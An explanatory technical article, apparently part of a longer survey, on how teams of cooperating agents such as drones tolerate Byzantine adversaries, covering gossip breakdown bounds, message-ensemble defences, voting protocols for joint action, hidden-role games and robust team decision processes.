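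In one simulation, ten agents had to choose a pair of robots for each of six tasks while an attacker inserted the value 10,000 on one random link per round. The new method found the best pair for all six tasks. An earlier method based on trimming chose the wrong pair for four of them, although the network was 4-robust. The new method's guarantee covers attacks on radio links, but it does not cover even one hostile drone that reports false costs of its own.

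### The breakdown point for gossip

Learning teams often use *gossip*, in which each agent repeatedly moves its parameters part of the way towards those of its neighbours. In *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2025) ask how many adversaries such a team can tolerate on an arbitrary network. Their guarantee requires communication to reduce the mean squared distance between the honest agents' parameters and their original average, but not to bring those agents into exact agreement.

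The answer depends on two numbers. The first, b, is the largest total weight that any honest agent gives to adversarial neighbours. If all links have weight 1, b is the neighbourhood limit f. The second, μ, is the *algebraic connectivity* of the honest network, which is low when only a few links connect two large parts of it. It is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the network's Laplacian matrix, which has each agent's total link weight on the diagonal and minus the weight of each link elsewhere.

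Gaucher and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on every network with given values of b and μ if

2b ≥ μ.

In a complete network with links of weight 1, μ equals the number of honest agents, so the team needs h > 2f, which is again n > 3f. In a sparse network, the limit on adversarial agents can be much lower. Ten honest drones in a ring have μ = 0.38, so the theory offers no guarantee if even one of them has an adversarial neighbour. Adding honest drones to the ring lowers μ.

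The eight drones in two groups have μ = 4. If adversaries join them, the bound allows each honest drone at most one adversarial neighbour. The exact condition for trimming gives the same limit, because the eight drones form a 2-robust network.

The practical rule that Gaucher and colleagues propose limits large differences instead of discarding them. With links of weight 1, an agent calculates how far each neighbour's value is from its own and reduces any difference larger than the 2b-th largest to that size. In the earlier example, the drone at 10 km has neighbours that differ from it by 1, 1, 2, 3, 590 and 590 km. With b = 2, the limit is the fourth largest difference, 2 km, so each false report counts as a difference of only 2 km. The proof for this rule needs 4b < μ. In a complete network, that means fewer than one fifth of the agents may be adversaries, so a team of seven drones can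 tolerate one. The eight drones in two groups narrowly fail this condition at b = 1, so the proof does not cover them.

These guarantees don't depend on the number of parameters, because they only require the agents to get closer to the honest average on the whole, not to stay within the convex hull of the honest vectors. But each round can also shift the average a little. Over many rounds these shifts add up, so the agents may end up farther from the original average than they started, even as they approach agreement.

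When 2b ≥ μ, some network with those values of b and μ fails, but not every such network does. A guarantee beyond this bound therefore has to use other information about how the agents are linked. To find weak points in a particular network, Gaucher and colleagues designed an attack that pushes the honest agents apart along the network's weakest division. In a test on handwritten digits, it disrupted three existing defences more than earlier attacks did, while their clipping rule withstood the attack well.

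## How many false messages can a trained policy withstand?

After training, a drone feeds its teammates' messages into a fixed policy, usually a neural network, which returns an action. Trimming extreme messages helps less at this stage because honest messages may describe different things. If one drone reports a shape near the harbour and another reports strong wind over the cliffs, neither report is an outlier. Sun and colleagues therefore look for agreement among the actions that the messages suggest. Mao and colleagues address a different danger, that false messages will persuade only some of the drones to start a joint manoeuvre.

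### Acting on small groups of messages

Ablated Message Ensemble, a method by Sun and colleagues, uses a policy that sees only k messages at a time. Suppose a drone receives m messages per step, one from each teammate, so m = n − 1. During training, which involves no adversaries, the drone picks k of these messages at random. After deployment, it runs the same policy on every group of k messages and collects the suggested actions. If it has to choose between options such as "turn left" and "turn right", it takes the one with the most votes. If the action is a number or a list of numbers, such as a speed and a heading, it takes the median of each number.

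In a team of nine, each drone receives eight messages. With k = 2, the messages form 28 pairs, so the drone runs its policy 28 times per decision. One false message can spoil the 7 pairs that contain it. Two can spoil 13, because they share one pair, and three can spoil 18.

The median is protected as long as more than half of the groups are clean, meaning that they contain no false message. If the clean groups suggest speeds between 40 and 50 km/h, the median lies in that range, just as it does for individual reports with an honest majority. Let C(a, b) be the number of ways to choose b items from a, and let f be the number of false messages. The condition is then

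C(m − f, k) > ½ × C(m, k).

For m = 8 and k = 2, half of all pairs is 14. Two false messages leave C(6, 2) = 15 clean pairs, which is just enough. Three leave C(5, 2) = 10, which is too few even though five of the eight messages are honest.

With k = 1, the condition becomes f < m/2, so more than half of the messages must be honest. But a single message may be of little use. Suppose each teammate hears a boat's distress signal and can report only its direction. Each report gives a line on the map, and the boat is where two of these lines cross, so a policy that receives only one message at a time can't locate it.

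The cost of a larger k is easiest to see in a big team. If a share p of the messages is false, a random message is honest with probability 1 − p, and a group of k messages is clean with probability of about (1 − p)^k. This exceeds one half only if

p < 1 − 2^(−1/k).

The limit on false messages is 50% for k = 1, 29% for k = 2 and 21% for k = 3. A policy that combines two messages at a time needs more than 71% of its messages to be honest, and one that combines three needs more than 79%. The limit is slightly stricter for small teams, because putting one honest message in a group leaves fewer to fill the rest of it.

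| Messages per group (k) | Largest f for n = 7 | Largest f for n = 9 | Largest f for n = 30 | Limit in a large team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 14 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 29% |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 21% |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 13% |

In statistics, the *generalized median* involves the same trade-off. It averages every group of k observations and takes the median of those averages. Nunkesser (2026) explains in *Revisiting Generalized Median Estimators* that k balances robustness against efficiency, since k = 1 gives the ordinary median and setting k to the number of observations gives the mean. One extreme value distorts every average that includes it, so the limits in the table apply to this estimator too. Robert Serfling, who helped introduce it, recommended k = 5.

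The number of groups grows quickly, reaching 118,755 for 29 observations and k = 5. Nunkesser's program evaluates all of them in 0.74 milliseconds. It visits the groups in an order that changes one member at a time, so it only has to update a sum. A drone in a team of 30 also receives 29 messages, but it has to run a neural network on every group. At one millisecond per run, a single decision would take about two minutes if the drone did the runs one after another.

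Sun and colleagues let such a drone use a random selection of the groups, so the guarantee holds only with some probability. With eight messages, two of them false, and k = 2, a drone that uses 25 of the 28 pairs has an 86% chance that most of them are clean. With a single pair, the chance is 54%. These figures apply to one decision, and a flight may involve hundreds. A guarantee that holds with high probability at one step weakens over many steps, and Sun and colleagues criticise an earlier defence for image classifiers for this reason.

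### What the guarantee says about reward

An action within the clean range isn't always a good one. If some clean pairs suggest passing a rock on the left and others on the right, the median may send the drone straight into it. Sun and colleagues acknowledge such cases and limit the loss of reward instead. Take any two actions within the clean range. Let ε_R be the largest possible difference between their immediate rewards, and ε_P the largest total difference between their probabilities for the next state. The attack then lowers the policy's expected return by at most

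(ε_R + γ V_max ε_P) / (1 − γ),

where V_max is the largest return, positive or negative, that any policy can have.

This limit is loose when the drone plans far ahead. Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1 point and γ is 0.99, so V_max can be as high as 100. If ε_R and ε_P are both 0.01, the permitted loss is 1 + 99 = 100 points, the most the drone could earn. The limit is useful only if the clean suggestions have almost identical effects in every state.

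When the policy chooses between separate options, the condition depends on how the groups vote. If f of the m messages are false, they can influence C(m, k) − C(m − f, k) of the groups of k messages. If the winning action has more votes than that, at least one clean group, with no false messages, must have voted for it. With eight messages and k = 2, the winner needs at least 8 of the 28 votes when one message is false, 14 when two are false and 19 when three are. With two false messages, the drone is sure to reach 14 votes only if at least 14 of the 15 clean pairs agree. With three, there are 10 clean pairs, so the adversaries can always keep the winner below 19.

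The drone can count the votes at every step to check whether the condition holds for the f it assumes. If it always holds, the return is at least the lowest the policy could earn without an attack, with the unluckiest random choice of messages at each step. Sun and colleagues suggest estimating this minimum by running the policy during training. A sample of runs can easily miss the worst one, so the true minimum may be lower than the estimate.

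### Three false messages out of eight

Sun and colleagues tested the method on two main tasks with k = 2, a setting that covers two false messages in each. In the first, nine agents search for food of their own colour and tell one another what they find. In the second, ten distributors restock three products and share the demand they observe. The adversaries sent random or distorted messages, or used reinforcement learning to find the messages that hurt one chosen victim most.

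With one or two adversaries, the protected agent earned about as much reward as it did without an attack. An unprotected agent earned much less and sometimes did worse than an agent that ignored all messages. Training against simulated attackers didn't help. Sun and colleagues suspect that the agent trained this way couldn't adapt because the team was large, the changes to the messages were large, and it couldn't identify the false messages.

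With three adversaries, the guarantee no longer holds, but the protected agent still earned more than the other two. In another task, nine agents each saw a small patch of a handwritten digit and exchanged messages they had learned to compose. The method kept its accuracy high even when random noise replaced six of the eight messages.

The noise test is weak evidence about deliberate attacks, because random messages don't push the votes in one direction. The learned attackers are a stronger test, but reinforcement learning may fail to find the most harmful attack. *Finding the Weakest Link* (2026) adds that earlier attacks corrupted arbitrarily chosen messages, or targeted teams so small that the choice didn't matter. The proof for two false messages covers every choice of senders, but the result for three depends on the attacks that Sun and colleagues tried.

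Sun and colleagues also found that, as expected, an agent using a larger k earned more when there was no attack but was more exposed when there was one. Removing suspicious messages first would ease this conflict. In a team of 30 with three false messages, the largest permitted k is 5, but it rises to 8 if the drone can discard one of the three. To find suspicious messages, they ran the policy on each message alone and measured how far the suggested action lay from the median suggestion. Two hacked agents in a team of eight stood out clearly. However, the check isn't guaranteed to work, and an adversary that knows about it could try to evade it by sending less extreme messages.

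A drone can also compare messages with what it has seen itself. In *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense*, Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) give the example of an agent that is told the target is at a spot where it has just searched and found nothing. Their method, ADMAC, scores each message's reliability from 0 to 1 and uses the score to weight the message's influence on the agent's action. Because the agent trusts its own observations, it can in principle reject a lie that most of its teammates repeat. But it can do so only when it has seen something relevant, and ADMAC has no tolerance bound. Yu and colleagues trained the scoring on random messages and one kind of calculated attack, so it may miss other attacks.

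### When only some agents need to act

Suppose the search drones find the boat and must lift a sailor from it. The lift takes three drones, and one or two would crash under the load. The team has five honest drones and one adversary (h = 5, f = 1). An honest drone counts as *willing* if it is close enough to help.

Mao and colleagues call this relaxed version of the generals' problem the Imperfect Byzantine Generals Problem. The task needs c agents. Only willing agents may act, and either at least c of them act or none do. If all honest agents are willing, at least c must act.

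A single vote can't achieve this. Suppose every willing drone announces that it is ready, and acts if it counts at least four announcements, including its own. If three honest drones are willing, the adversary can announce its readiness to only one of them. That drone counts four and acts, while the other two count three and don't. Whatever the threshold, if the honest announcements fall one short, the adversary can choose which of the willing drones act.

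The protocol of Mao and colleagues repeats the vote for a number of rounds that nobody knows in advance. In each round, a willing drone stays in only if it counts at least c + f announcements, four in this example, and a drone that drops out can't return. A shared random source reveals when the last round has come. Each drone still in then counts the announcements once more and acts if there are at least c, which is three here.

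| Willing honest drones | What the adversary can do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | Raise a drone's count to three at most | All drop out and nobody acts |
| 3 | Choose whether each drone counts three or four | Three act, nobody acts, or the lift fails |
| 4 or 5 | Nothing, since the honest announcements are enough | All of them act |

The lift can fail only when exactly three honest drones are willing. If the adversary supports all three in every round, they all stay in and act. If it supports only two, the third drops out. In the next round, the remaining two count at most three, fewer than the four they need to stay in, so both drop out and nobody acts. But if the next count is the final one, three is enough, and the two begin the lift without a third. The adversary can split the group only once, so it has to guess which round will be the last.

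The adversary's chance of success is therefore at most the probability of the most likely number of rounds. Mao and colleagues describe the confidence as high, but they allowed at most five rounds in their experiments. Five probabilities that add up to one can't all be below 20%, so the proven confidence is at most 80% per vote. Lowering the risk to 1% would take at least 100 possible numbers of rounds. If three honest drones face ten such votes and the adversary has a 20% chance each time, it has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

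The protocol also depends on the random source, which Mao and colleagues model on Michael Rabin's 1983 work on a randomised version of the generals' problem. All honest drones must learn at the same moment that the last round has come, and the adversary, which belongs to the team, must not find out a round earlier. If it does, it can make the lift fail whenever exactly three honest drones are willing. A team without a trusted source would need another way to produce random numbers that no adversary can predict or influence.

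### How much this gains over full agreement

Cooperation is certain only when at least c + f honest agents are willing, so the team needs h ≥ c + f. No other protocol can work with fewer. Suppose the lift takes four drones (c = 4), the team has seven members, and up to two of them may be adversaries (f = 2). Five drones announce that they are ready and two say they aren't. If the two unwilling drones are the adversaries, all five honest drones are willing and at least four must act. If two of the five ready drones are adversaries, only three honest drones are willing and none may act. The adversaries can follow the protocol in both cases, so the honest drones can't tell which case they are in.

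Since n = h + f, the condition is n ≥ c + 2f, and the largest share of adversaries the team can tolerate is

f/n ≤ ½ × (1 − c/n).

This is the basis of the claim that the protocol tolerates up to 50% adversaries. The share approaches 50% only if the task needs a tiny part of the team. The classical condition for full agreement without signatures is n > 3f, where n is the number of agents and f is the number of adversaries, so it requires at least 2f + 1 honest agents. The new requirement of c + f honest agents is lower only if c, the number of agents the task needs, is at most f.

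A team of 22 can tolerate ten adversaries in a task that needs two agents, compared with seven under the classical condition. If the task needs eight agents, the team can tolerate seven, the same as under the classical condition. A team of seven drones gains nothing in any task that needs two or more of them. It can tolerate two adversaries if the task needs two or three drones, as under the classical condition, and only one if it needs four or five.

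Full agreement can also solve the problem without a random source. If the drones use a broadcast protocol to obtain identical lists of who is willing, they can act whenever the list has at least c + f names. At least c of those names belong to honest drones, which all make the same decision, so the lift never starts with too few. This method requires n ≥ c + 2f and, without signatures, n > 3f. Signatures and a known limit on message delays remove the second condition.

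For 22 agents and two adversaries, the original recursive protocol of Lamport and colleagues sends 185,262 messages to build the lists, while the new protocol, with five rounds of voting after the first announcement, sends at most 2,772.

### The comparison of defences

Mao and colleagues trained agents to decide when to propose joint action, and the protocol determined whether they went ahead. They then froze the agents' policies and trained adversaries to send the most harmful messages they could find. The table gives the return under attack as a percentage of the return without an attack. *Recursive training* means alternating between training the agents and training their attackers. A dash means training didn't converge.

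| Task | h | c | f | Voting protocol | Ablated Message Ensemble | ADMAC | Recursive training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt, 1 prey | 4 | 2 | 1 | 96.1% | 62.4% | 25.6% | 0% |
| Hunt, 2 prey | 5 | 2 | 1 | 97.9% | 42.6% | 14.0% | 3.7% |
| Hunt, 4 prey | 20 | 2 | 2 | 100% | 79.3% | – | 0% |
| Hunt, 1 prey | 20 | 4 | 2 | 100% | 100% | 54.1% | 16.5% |
| Hallway | 3 | 2 | 1 | 96.7% | 6.3% | 6.4% | 0% |
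| Hallway | 10 | 5 | 2 | 100% | 13.1% | 7.4% | – |
| StarCraft, 4 banelings | 4 | 3 | 1 | 98.4% | 92.9% | 64.5% | 20.4% |
| StarCraft, 3 zealots | 3 | 2 | 1 | 51.5% | – | – | 6.2% |

In the hunts, predators must attack their prey together. In Hallway, agents must reach a destination at the same moment. The other two tasks come from the video game StarCraft II, where units must attack an enemy simultaneously. Adversaries never make up more than a quarter of the team, so all eight tasks satisfy n > 3f. The experiments therefore don't test the claim that the protocol can go beyond the classical limit.

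The low scores for Ablated Message Ensemble need to be interpreted with care. Mao and colleagues wrote their own version because the published code handles only continuous actions. In the larger Hallway task, each agent receives 11 messages, of which two may be false. They set k to 4, so only 126 of the 330 groups contain no false messages and the majority condition fails. With k = 3, it would have held narrowly, with 84 clean groups out of 165.

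In the smaller Hallway task they used k = 1, which satisfies the condition, and the score was still only 6.3%. The method protects each agent's own action, but not the coordination between agents. Suppose one honest teammate tells an honest agent that it is ready, which favours going, and another says that it isn't, which favours waiting. The adversary's message then decides which action wins. The winning action has two of the three votes, more than the one vote that a false message can influence, so the agent counts it as safe. The adversary can therefore make one honest agent go and another wait without violating the guarantee. Mao and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that more than one action may be able to win the majority.

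This problem couldn't arise in Sun and colleagues' two main tasks, where one agent's actions don't affect another's. Each team tested its method on the kind of task the method was designed for. Mao and colleagues attribute ADMAC's low scores to its training on specific attacks.

The voting protocol is less effective when two of three zealots have to attack a roach together while it fires at them from a distance. The team keeps only 51.5% of its return, compared with 96.7% in the smaller Hallway task, even though the numbers of honest agents, adversaries and required participants are the same. The likely reason is that the protocol is designed to prevent a partial attack but can't prevent the losses that the zealots suffer while they wait. Cooperation is certain only if all three are willing at once. If just two are, the adversary can block the attack by staying silent.

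Mao and colleagues measured how this caution affects reward in a simpler task with six honest agents, two adversaries and c = 4. The adversaries claimed to be ready at random, with a fixed probability. With a threshold of six, the team earned an average reward of 0.052 per step if the adversaries always claimed to be ready, and nothing if they never did. With a threshold of four, which assumes no adversaries, the team lost 0.191 per step if they always claimed to be ready and earned 0.052 if they never did. Averaged over eleven probabilities, the threshold of six did slightly better, with a reward of 0.006 compared with −0.008.

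These votes concern a yes-or-no question that everyone already understands. Mao and colleagues also tested the protocol in a simulated network of sensors tracking a moving target. A sensor that sees the target in a new place proposes a vote among its neighbours, and sensors that accept the new position pass it on in the same way. All the sensors' estimates followed the target closely. Before voting, however, the neighbours must agree on which position the vote is about, and they do this by ordinary Byzantine agreement. The proof allows at most one adversary in a neighbourhood of at least four sensors, which is the classical condition n > 3f with f = 1.

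## Does an honest majority help when adversaries act in the world?

Voting and trimming let honest agents compare reports before relying on them, but a teammate's action can do harm before they can respond. For example, a hostile drone can ram its neighbour into the sea before the others can vote. When adversaries can act like this, how much an honest majority helps depends mostly on how much damage one adversary can do and what the other agents know about it.

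### Why filtering comes too late

A false report about the boat doesn't change the boat's position, so once the server has discarded the report, the search continues from the same state as before. An adversary's action can change the state itself, because the next state depends on the whole joint action, including the adversary's part. Even if the honest drones identify the adversary immediately, they have to continue from the state it has left them in.

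*Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures this after-effect separately. It defines robustness as how well a trained team performs during a disturbance, and resilience as how well the team performs in a new episode that starts from the state the disturbance left behind. Six of the study's 13 types of disturbance affect actions. A message filter might improve robustness, but it can't repair the starting state used to measure resilience.

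In some attacks, the adversarial agent does little more than leave its teammates. In a StarCraft experiment from *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an attacker controlled one unit on a team. Under some attacks, the unit walked out of the enemy's sight and stayed hidden even after its teammates had lost. Under others, it hid until the team was almost defeated, then approached the enemy, sometimes luring teammates along. *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a similar unit that stayed behind while the others fought. Its behaviour also affected its teammates' decisions, which led to their defeat.

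An attacker can exploit this influence. In *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (2023), a second learning agent works out which actions by the honest agents would hurt the team most, and the attacker learns behaviour that steers them towards those actions. The attacker doesn't need access to the internals of their policies. The attack worked in simulations and on a swarm of real robots. It relied on the honest majority following its policies correctly, which it did throughout.

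### How many honest agents does a lift need?

The following example is an illustration, not a published theorem. A lift succeeds if the upward pull is at least that of k drones. All h honest drones pull upwards together, and they don't know which f of their teammates are adversaries.

If the adversaries can only withhold effort, the lift needs h ≥ k. It doesn't matter how many idle drones hover nearby. If each adversary can pull downwards and cancel one honest drone, the lift needs h ≥ k + f. More generally, if each can cancel w honest drones, the condition is

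h ≥ k + wf, or n ≥ k + (1 + w)f.

If one adversary can cut the cable, no number of honest drones is enough.

| What one adversary can do | Condition | Largest f for n = 7, k = 3 | Largest f for n = 100, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold its own effort | h ≥ k | 4 | 97 |
| Cancel one honest drone | h ≥ k + f | 2 | 48 |
| Cancel two honest drones | h ≥ k + 2f | 1 | 32 |
| Wreck the lift alone | f = 0 | 0 | 0 |

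When k = 1, the team needs n > 2f if each adversary can cancel one honest drone, and n > 3f if each can cancel two. These are the same majority and two-thirds conditions as before, but no drone lies in this example, so they depend only on how hard an adversary can pull. An adversary as strong as five drones would raise the condition to n > 6f.

The limit also depends on how many drones the task needs. If a lift needs all seven, one drone can make it fail simply by doing nothing, so the team cannot tolerate any adversaries. The example also assumes that the honest drones have already agreed to lift. If they first have to find out who is ready, the adversaries can interfere with that decision too, as in the voting protocol of Mao and colleagues.

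### A majority that cannot aim

Adversaries can do more lasting harm if they remove honest agents. The party game Mafia is a simple model of this, and Braverman, Etesami and Mossel (2008) worked out in *Mafia* how many adversaries it takes to win. In each round, all the players vote to eliminate one player, and then the adversaries secretly eliminate an honest one. Only the adversaries know the other players' roles.

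As long as honest players are in the majority, they control every vote, but they can't do better than eliminate someone at random, because the adversaries can take part in the discussion exactly as honest players would. To make the choice random, everyone announces a number at the same moment, and the sum determines who is eliminated. One honest player's random number is enough to make the sum unpredictable, and the honest majority enforces the result.

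The adversaries' share grows from round to round. Each round removes two players, but only the vote can remove an adversary, and it does so with probability f/n. When the population falls by 1%, the number of adversaries falls by only about half a percent on average, so it shrinks in proportion to the square root of the population. If a game starts with 100 adversaries among 10,000 players, about ten adversaries remain when the population reaches 100, and about two remain when it reaches four. The two sides then have similar chances of winning, even though 99% of the players were honest at the start. Braverman and colleagues prove that this holds in general when f is on the order of √n.

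Even a lone adversary does quite well. It has to survive every vote, so against six honest players its chance of winning is

6/7 × 4/5 × 2/3 ≈ 46%.

Against 100 honest players it is still about 12%.

If one honest player is a detective who can check one player's role per round, however, the adversaries need a fixed share of the population to have a comparable chance of winning. *How to Defeat a Mafia (of Size 1)* (Brand, 2026) gives the best strategy for one detective against one adversary. The adversary would eliminate the detective if it revealed itself too early, so the detective anonymously issues a list of all the other players in random order, encrypted in pieces so that no player can read it alone. The players eliminate people from the front of the list while the detective checks from the back. When the detective finds the adversary, it broadcasts the name with a digital signature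 that matches the list, and everyone votes to eliminate that player.

Honest players must stay in the majority for the cryptography behind the anonymous list to work, but it is the detective's ability to check a fact that improves the odds.

### What a trusted coordinator could add

*Hidden-Role Games* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) separates these two contributions more generally. In its model, a trusted coordinator receives private reports and sends each agent an instruction. The familiar conditions still apply to this communication. If the agents have private channels and a public broadcast channel, an honest majority can simulate the coordinator through secure multi-party computation, a set of cryptographic methods for calculating a joint result without revealing anyone's input. Without the broadcast channel, more than two thirds of the agents must be honest.

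But the coordinator doesn't know who the adversaries are either, and it can't control what they do. Carminati and colleagues illustrate this with an n-player game in which one player, chosen at random, is an adversary. All players choose 0 or 1 simultaneously, and the team wins only if all n choices match.

The coordinator's best method is to pick one of n + 1 equally likely plans. The first plan gives every player the same number, and each of the other n plans gives a different player the opposite number from everyone else. The coordinator also chooses the common number at random, so the adversary learns nothing from its own instruction. If the adversary obeys, the team wins only under the first plan, and if it disobeys, the team wins only under the plan that gave it the opposite number. The team's chance of winning is 1/(n + 1) in either case.

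That is 25% for three players, 12.5% for seven and 1% for 99, so each additional honest player makes the team worse off. If the honest players knew who the adversary was, they could agree on a number without telling it and win half the time at any team size.

This game is extreme because it requires unanimity. Carminati and colleagues also calculate how much a team can lose in any such game from not knowing its members' roles. In the worst case, this ignorance divides the value by the number of possible coalitions, which is 21 with two adversaries among seven agents and 91 with two among 14.

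A small amount of shared information can remove the loss completely, without adding any honest players. In another of their examples, two honest players and one adversary vote to elect a winner, and the honest side wins if an honest player is elected. The adversary claims to be honest, so the others can do no better than choose at random, which wins two thirds of the time. But suppose the two honest players hold different cards, one marked A and the other B, and everyone announces a card. The adversary has to claim A or B, which duplicates an honest player's announcement. Whoever makes the unique announcement must be honest, so the honest players elect that person and always win.

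### The Byzantine team decision process

These games have fixed rules that everyone knows. A learning team also has to find out how its environment works, and the damage from an action may appear many steps later. Sun and Wang model this case as what they call a Byzantine team Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP is the standard model of a decision maker that sees the full state. One central policy plans an action for every agent over H steps. The same hidden coalition is present in every episode and can replace its own members' actions at each step.

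Sun and Wang write v* for the highest worst-case value W(π) that any policy π can achieve against this coalition.

They show that the problem is equivalent to a *robust* Markov decision process. In an ordinary one, a state and an action determine fixed probabilities for the reward and the next state. In a robust one, they determine a set of possible probabilities, and the decision maker prepares for the worst member of the set. Here the set contains every outcome the coalition can produce by changing its part of the plan, and all random mixtures of those outcomes.

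Suppose the last step of a rescue offers two plans. A joint lift earns 10 points if everyone cooperates and nothing if the hostile drone lets go. Dropping a raft earns 6 points with cooperation and 5 with sabotage. The worst-case scores are 0 and 5, so the team should drop the raft, and reaching this state is worth 5 points. The team can now evaluate the step before, and so on back to the start:

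V(state) = the highest, over plans, of the lowest, over replacements, of E[reward + V(next state)]

This works because the coalition's choice in one situation doesn't restrict its choice in another. If the coalition could interfere only three times per flight, for example, the team would also have to track how many interventions were left.

The formula assumes an *informed* adversary, which sees the plan before it acts. The team gains nothing by choosing its plan at random against such an adversary. But randomness can be essential against a *blind* adversary, which has to choose its replacement without seeing the current plan. Suppose an honest drone drops a raft on the left or right of the boat, and a hostile drone can block one side. An informed adversary always blocks the side the honest drone chose, so the worst-case value is zero. Against a blind adversary, the honest drone can toss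 a coin to choose a side and succeed half the time. A fleet may therefore gain by keeping its plan secret, even if it can't reduce the number of adversaries.

The model and its theorems don't require an honest majority. The coalition may be any subset of the team, even all of it. Its size matters only through v*, which can't rise when more agents join, because the larger group can always do what the smaller one did. In the lifting example with seven drones, k = 3 and adversaries that each cancel one honest drone, v* is 1 with up to two adversaries and 0 with three or more. When v* is 0, every policy achieves the best possible worst-case value, so a guarantee of getting close to v* holds but is useless.

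### What a perfect record leaves open

The team can't calculate v* directly, because it doesn't know which agents are in the coalition or what effects actions have. It has to learn from experience, and it sees only its own plans, the rewards and the states. Many methods for learning robust policies assume that some of the data come from normal conditions, but here the coalition may have influenced every observation.

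Sun and Wang measure learning by *regret*, the total shortfall from a benchmark over K episodes. *Return regret* compares v* with the return the team can expect given what the adversaries actually do. *Security regret* compares v* with the worst-case value of each policy the team uses. A policy can do well on return regret and badly on security regret if the adversaries haven't yet done as much damage as they could.

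They prove that experience may never reveal the difference. In a drone version of their proof, two drones try to lift a load. Drone 1 is honest and attaches its cable to the left or right hook. One hook is strong enough for drone 1 to lift the load alone, but nobody knows which. Drone 2 is hostile and can help or let go. The lift succeeds if drone 2 helps or if drone 1 chose the strong hook.

Drone 2 helps on all 1,000 flights. Every lift succeeds whichever hook drone 1 uses, so the return regret is zero and the record is the same whether the strong hook is on the left or the right. The best policy always uses the strong hook and has a worst-case value of 1. If drone 1 always uses the left hook, its security regret is zero if that hook is the strong one and 1,000 if it isn't. If it chooses at random, its expected security regret is 500 in both cases. For any method, the expected security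 regrets in the two cases add up to 1,000, so at least one of them is 500 or more.

The security regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of flights, and no algorithm that learns only from such records can prevent this. Knowing that drone 2 is the hostile one doesn't help, and neither does a larger honest majority. Adding 98 honest drones that play no part in the lift would make the team 99% honest and leave the argument unchanged. The adversaries in the earlier two-worlds argument needed half the team to make two situations look alike, but here one adversary does so by behaving well.

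The argument depends on what the team can observe. If an engineer tested each hook with a weight, one test would answer a question that 1,000 successful flights couldn't.

### Learning from an adversary that attacks

Sun and Wang also give a learning method with an upper limit on security regret. With S states and A possible joint actions, the expected regret is at most of the order of

H²S√(AK) + E[D],

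leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. D is the *response gap*, the total difference between the return the team could expect given the adversaries' actual behaviour and the worst-case value of its policies. In the hook example, D accounts for all of the security regret.

The first term grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so its average per episode halves when the team flies four times as often. The method achieves this without identifying the coalition or working out which actions it replaced. Directly adapting earlier work by Appel and Kosoy would have made the first term √S times as large, or ten times as large with 100 states.

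The second term depends on the adversaries. If they do their worst against every policy, D is zero and the team's average security regret falls towards zero. If they always come within 0.01 points of the worst they could do, D adds at most 0.01 per episode. The team therefore learns most from adversaries that attack as hard as they can from the first flight. While adversaries wait for an important mission, the team learns nothing about its weaknesses, and D grows with every flight on which the team uses a vulnerable policy.

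The limit is far from practical even when D is zero. With the constants included, the limit for the two-drone lift falls below one point per flight, the most the team could lose anyway, only after about five million flights. The number of joint actions also grows exponentially with the size of the team. Seven drones with five actions each have 78,125 joint actions, and an eighth drone, honest or not, multiplies the limit's first term by about 2.2. The method must also solve a difficult optimisation problem almost exactly before each episode. Sun and Wang assume that it can but don't provide an efficient way to do so.

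A designer can produce harmful behaviour before a real attack by training the team against a chosen number of simulated adversaries. In the hook example, a simulated drone 2 that sometimes let go would soon show which hook was strong, provided the simulator modelled the hooks correctly.

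## How does an assumed number of adversaries limit the attacks a policy must handle?

Designers who train a team against simulated adversaries must decide how many to simulate. A team of ten drones has 1,024 possible coalitions of hostile drones, counting the empty one, in which every drone is honest. If at most one drone may be hostile, only 11 remain. This makes training far easier, but it limits only which coalitions can attack, and a hostile drone can still take any action.

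### The worst coalition

The worst-case value of a joint policy π against at most f adversaries is

W_f(π) = the lowest expected return of π, over all coalitions of at most f agents and all their behaviours,

and the designer wants the policy with the highest W_f(π). Call that highest value v_f. The designer settles on π first, and the adversaries then use the coalition and the behaviour that hurt π most, so one policy has to hold up against every coalition.

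The number of coalitions is C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, f), where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i agents from n.

| Largest f | n = 7 | n = 10 | n = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 8 | 11 | 41 |
| 2 | 29 | 56 | 821 |
| 3 | 64 | 176 | 10,701 |
| No limit | 128 | 1,024 | about 1.1 × 10¹² |

Raising f never increases W_f(π), because every coalition allowed when f = 1 is still allowed when f = 2. It never increases v_f either. The best policy for two adversaries earns at least v₂ against one, so v₁ is at least v₂.

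A larger coalition can do whatever a smaller one can, so the worst case for ten drones and f = 3 can be found among the 120 coalitions with exactly three members. Without a limit, the worst case occurs when all ten drones are adversaries. The policy π then controls no actions, so every policy has the same worst-case value and the designer has no reason to prefer one to another.

Drawing coalitions at random doesn't solve the problem, because only 386 of the 1,024 coalitions (38%) leave honest drones in the majority. Most of the training would go into teams that may have little chance of succeeding.

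### Too many or too few

Under a milder version of the same assumption, each agent trusts itself but treats all its teammates as hostile, so f = n − 1. Suppose seven drones choose a load before take-off. A load of k units needs k drones to lift it and earns k points, or nothing if it falls. Adversaries don't pull, so a team that plans for f adversaries chooses a load of 7 − f. With f = 6, the team chooses a load of one unit, which a single drone can lift without cooperation.

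| Planned f | Load | Points with no adversary | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The team scores one point less for each adversary it plans for but doesn't have, and it loses the whole load if there is even one more adversary than it planned for. A team that plans for six adversaries lifts a single unit, which one drone could have carried alone, so it gains nothing from working together even when all seven drones are honest.

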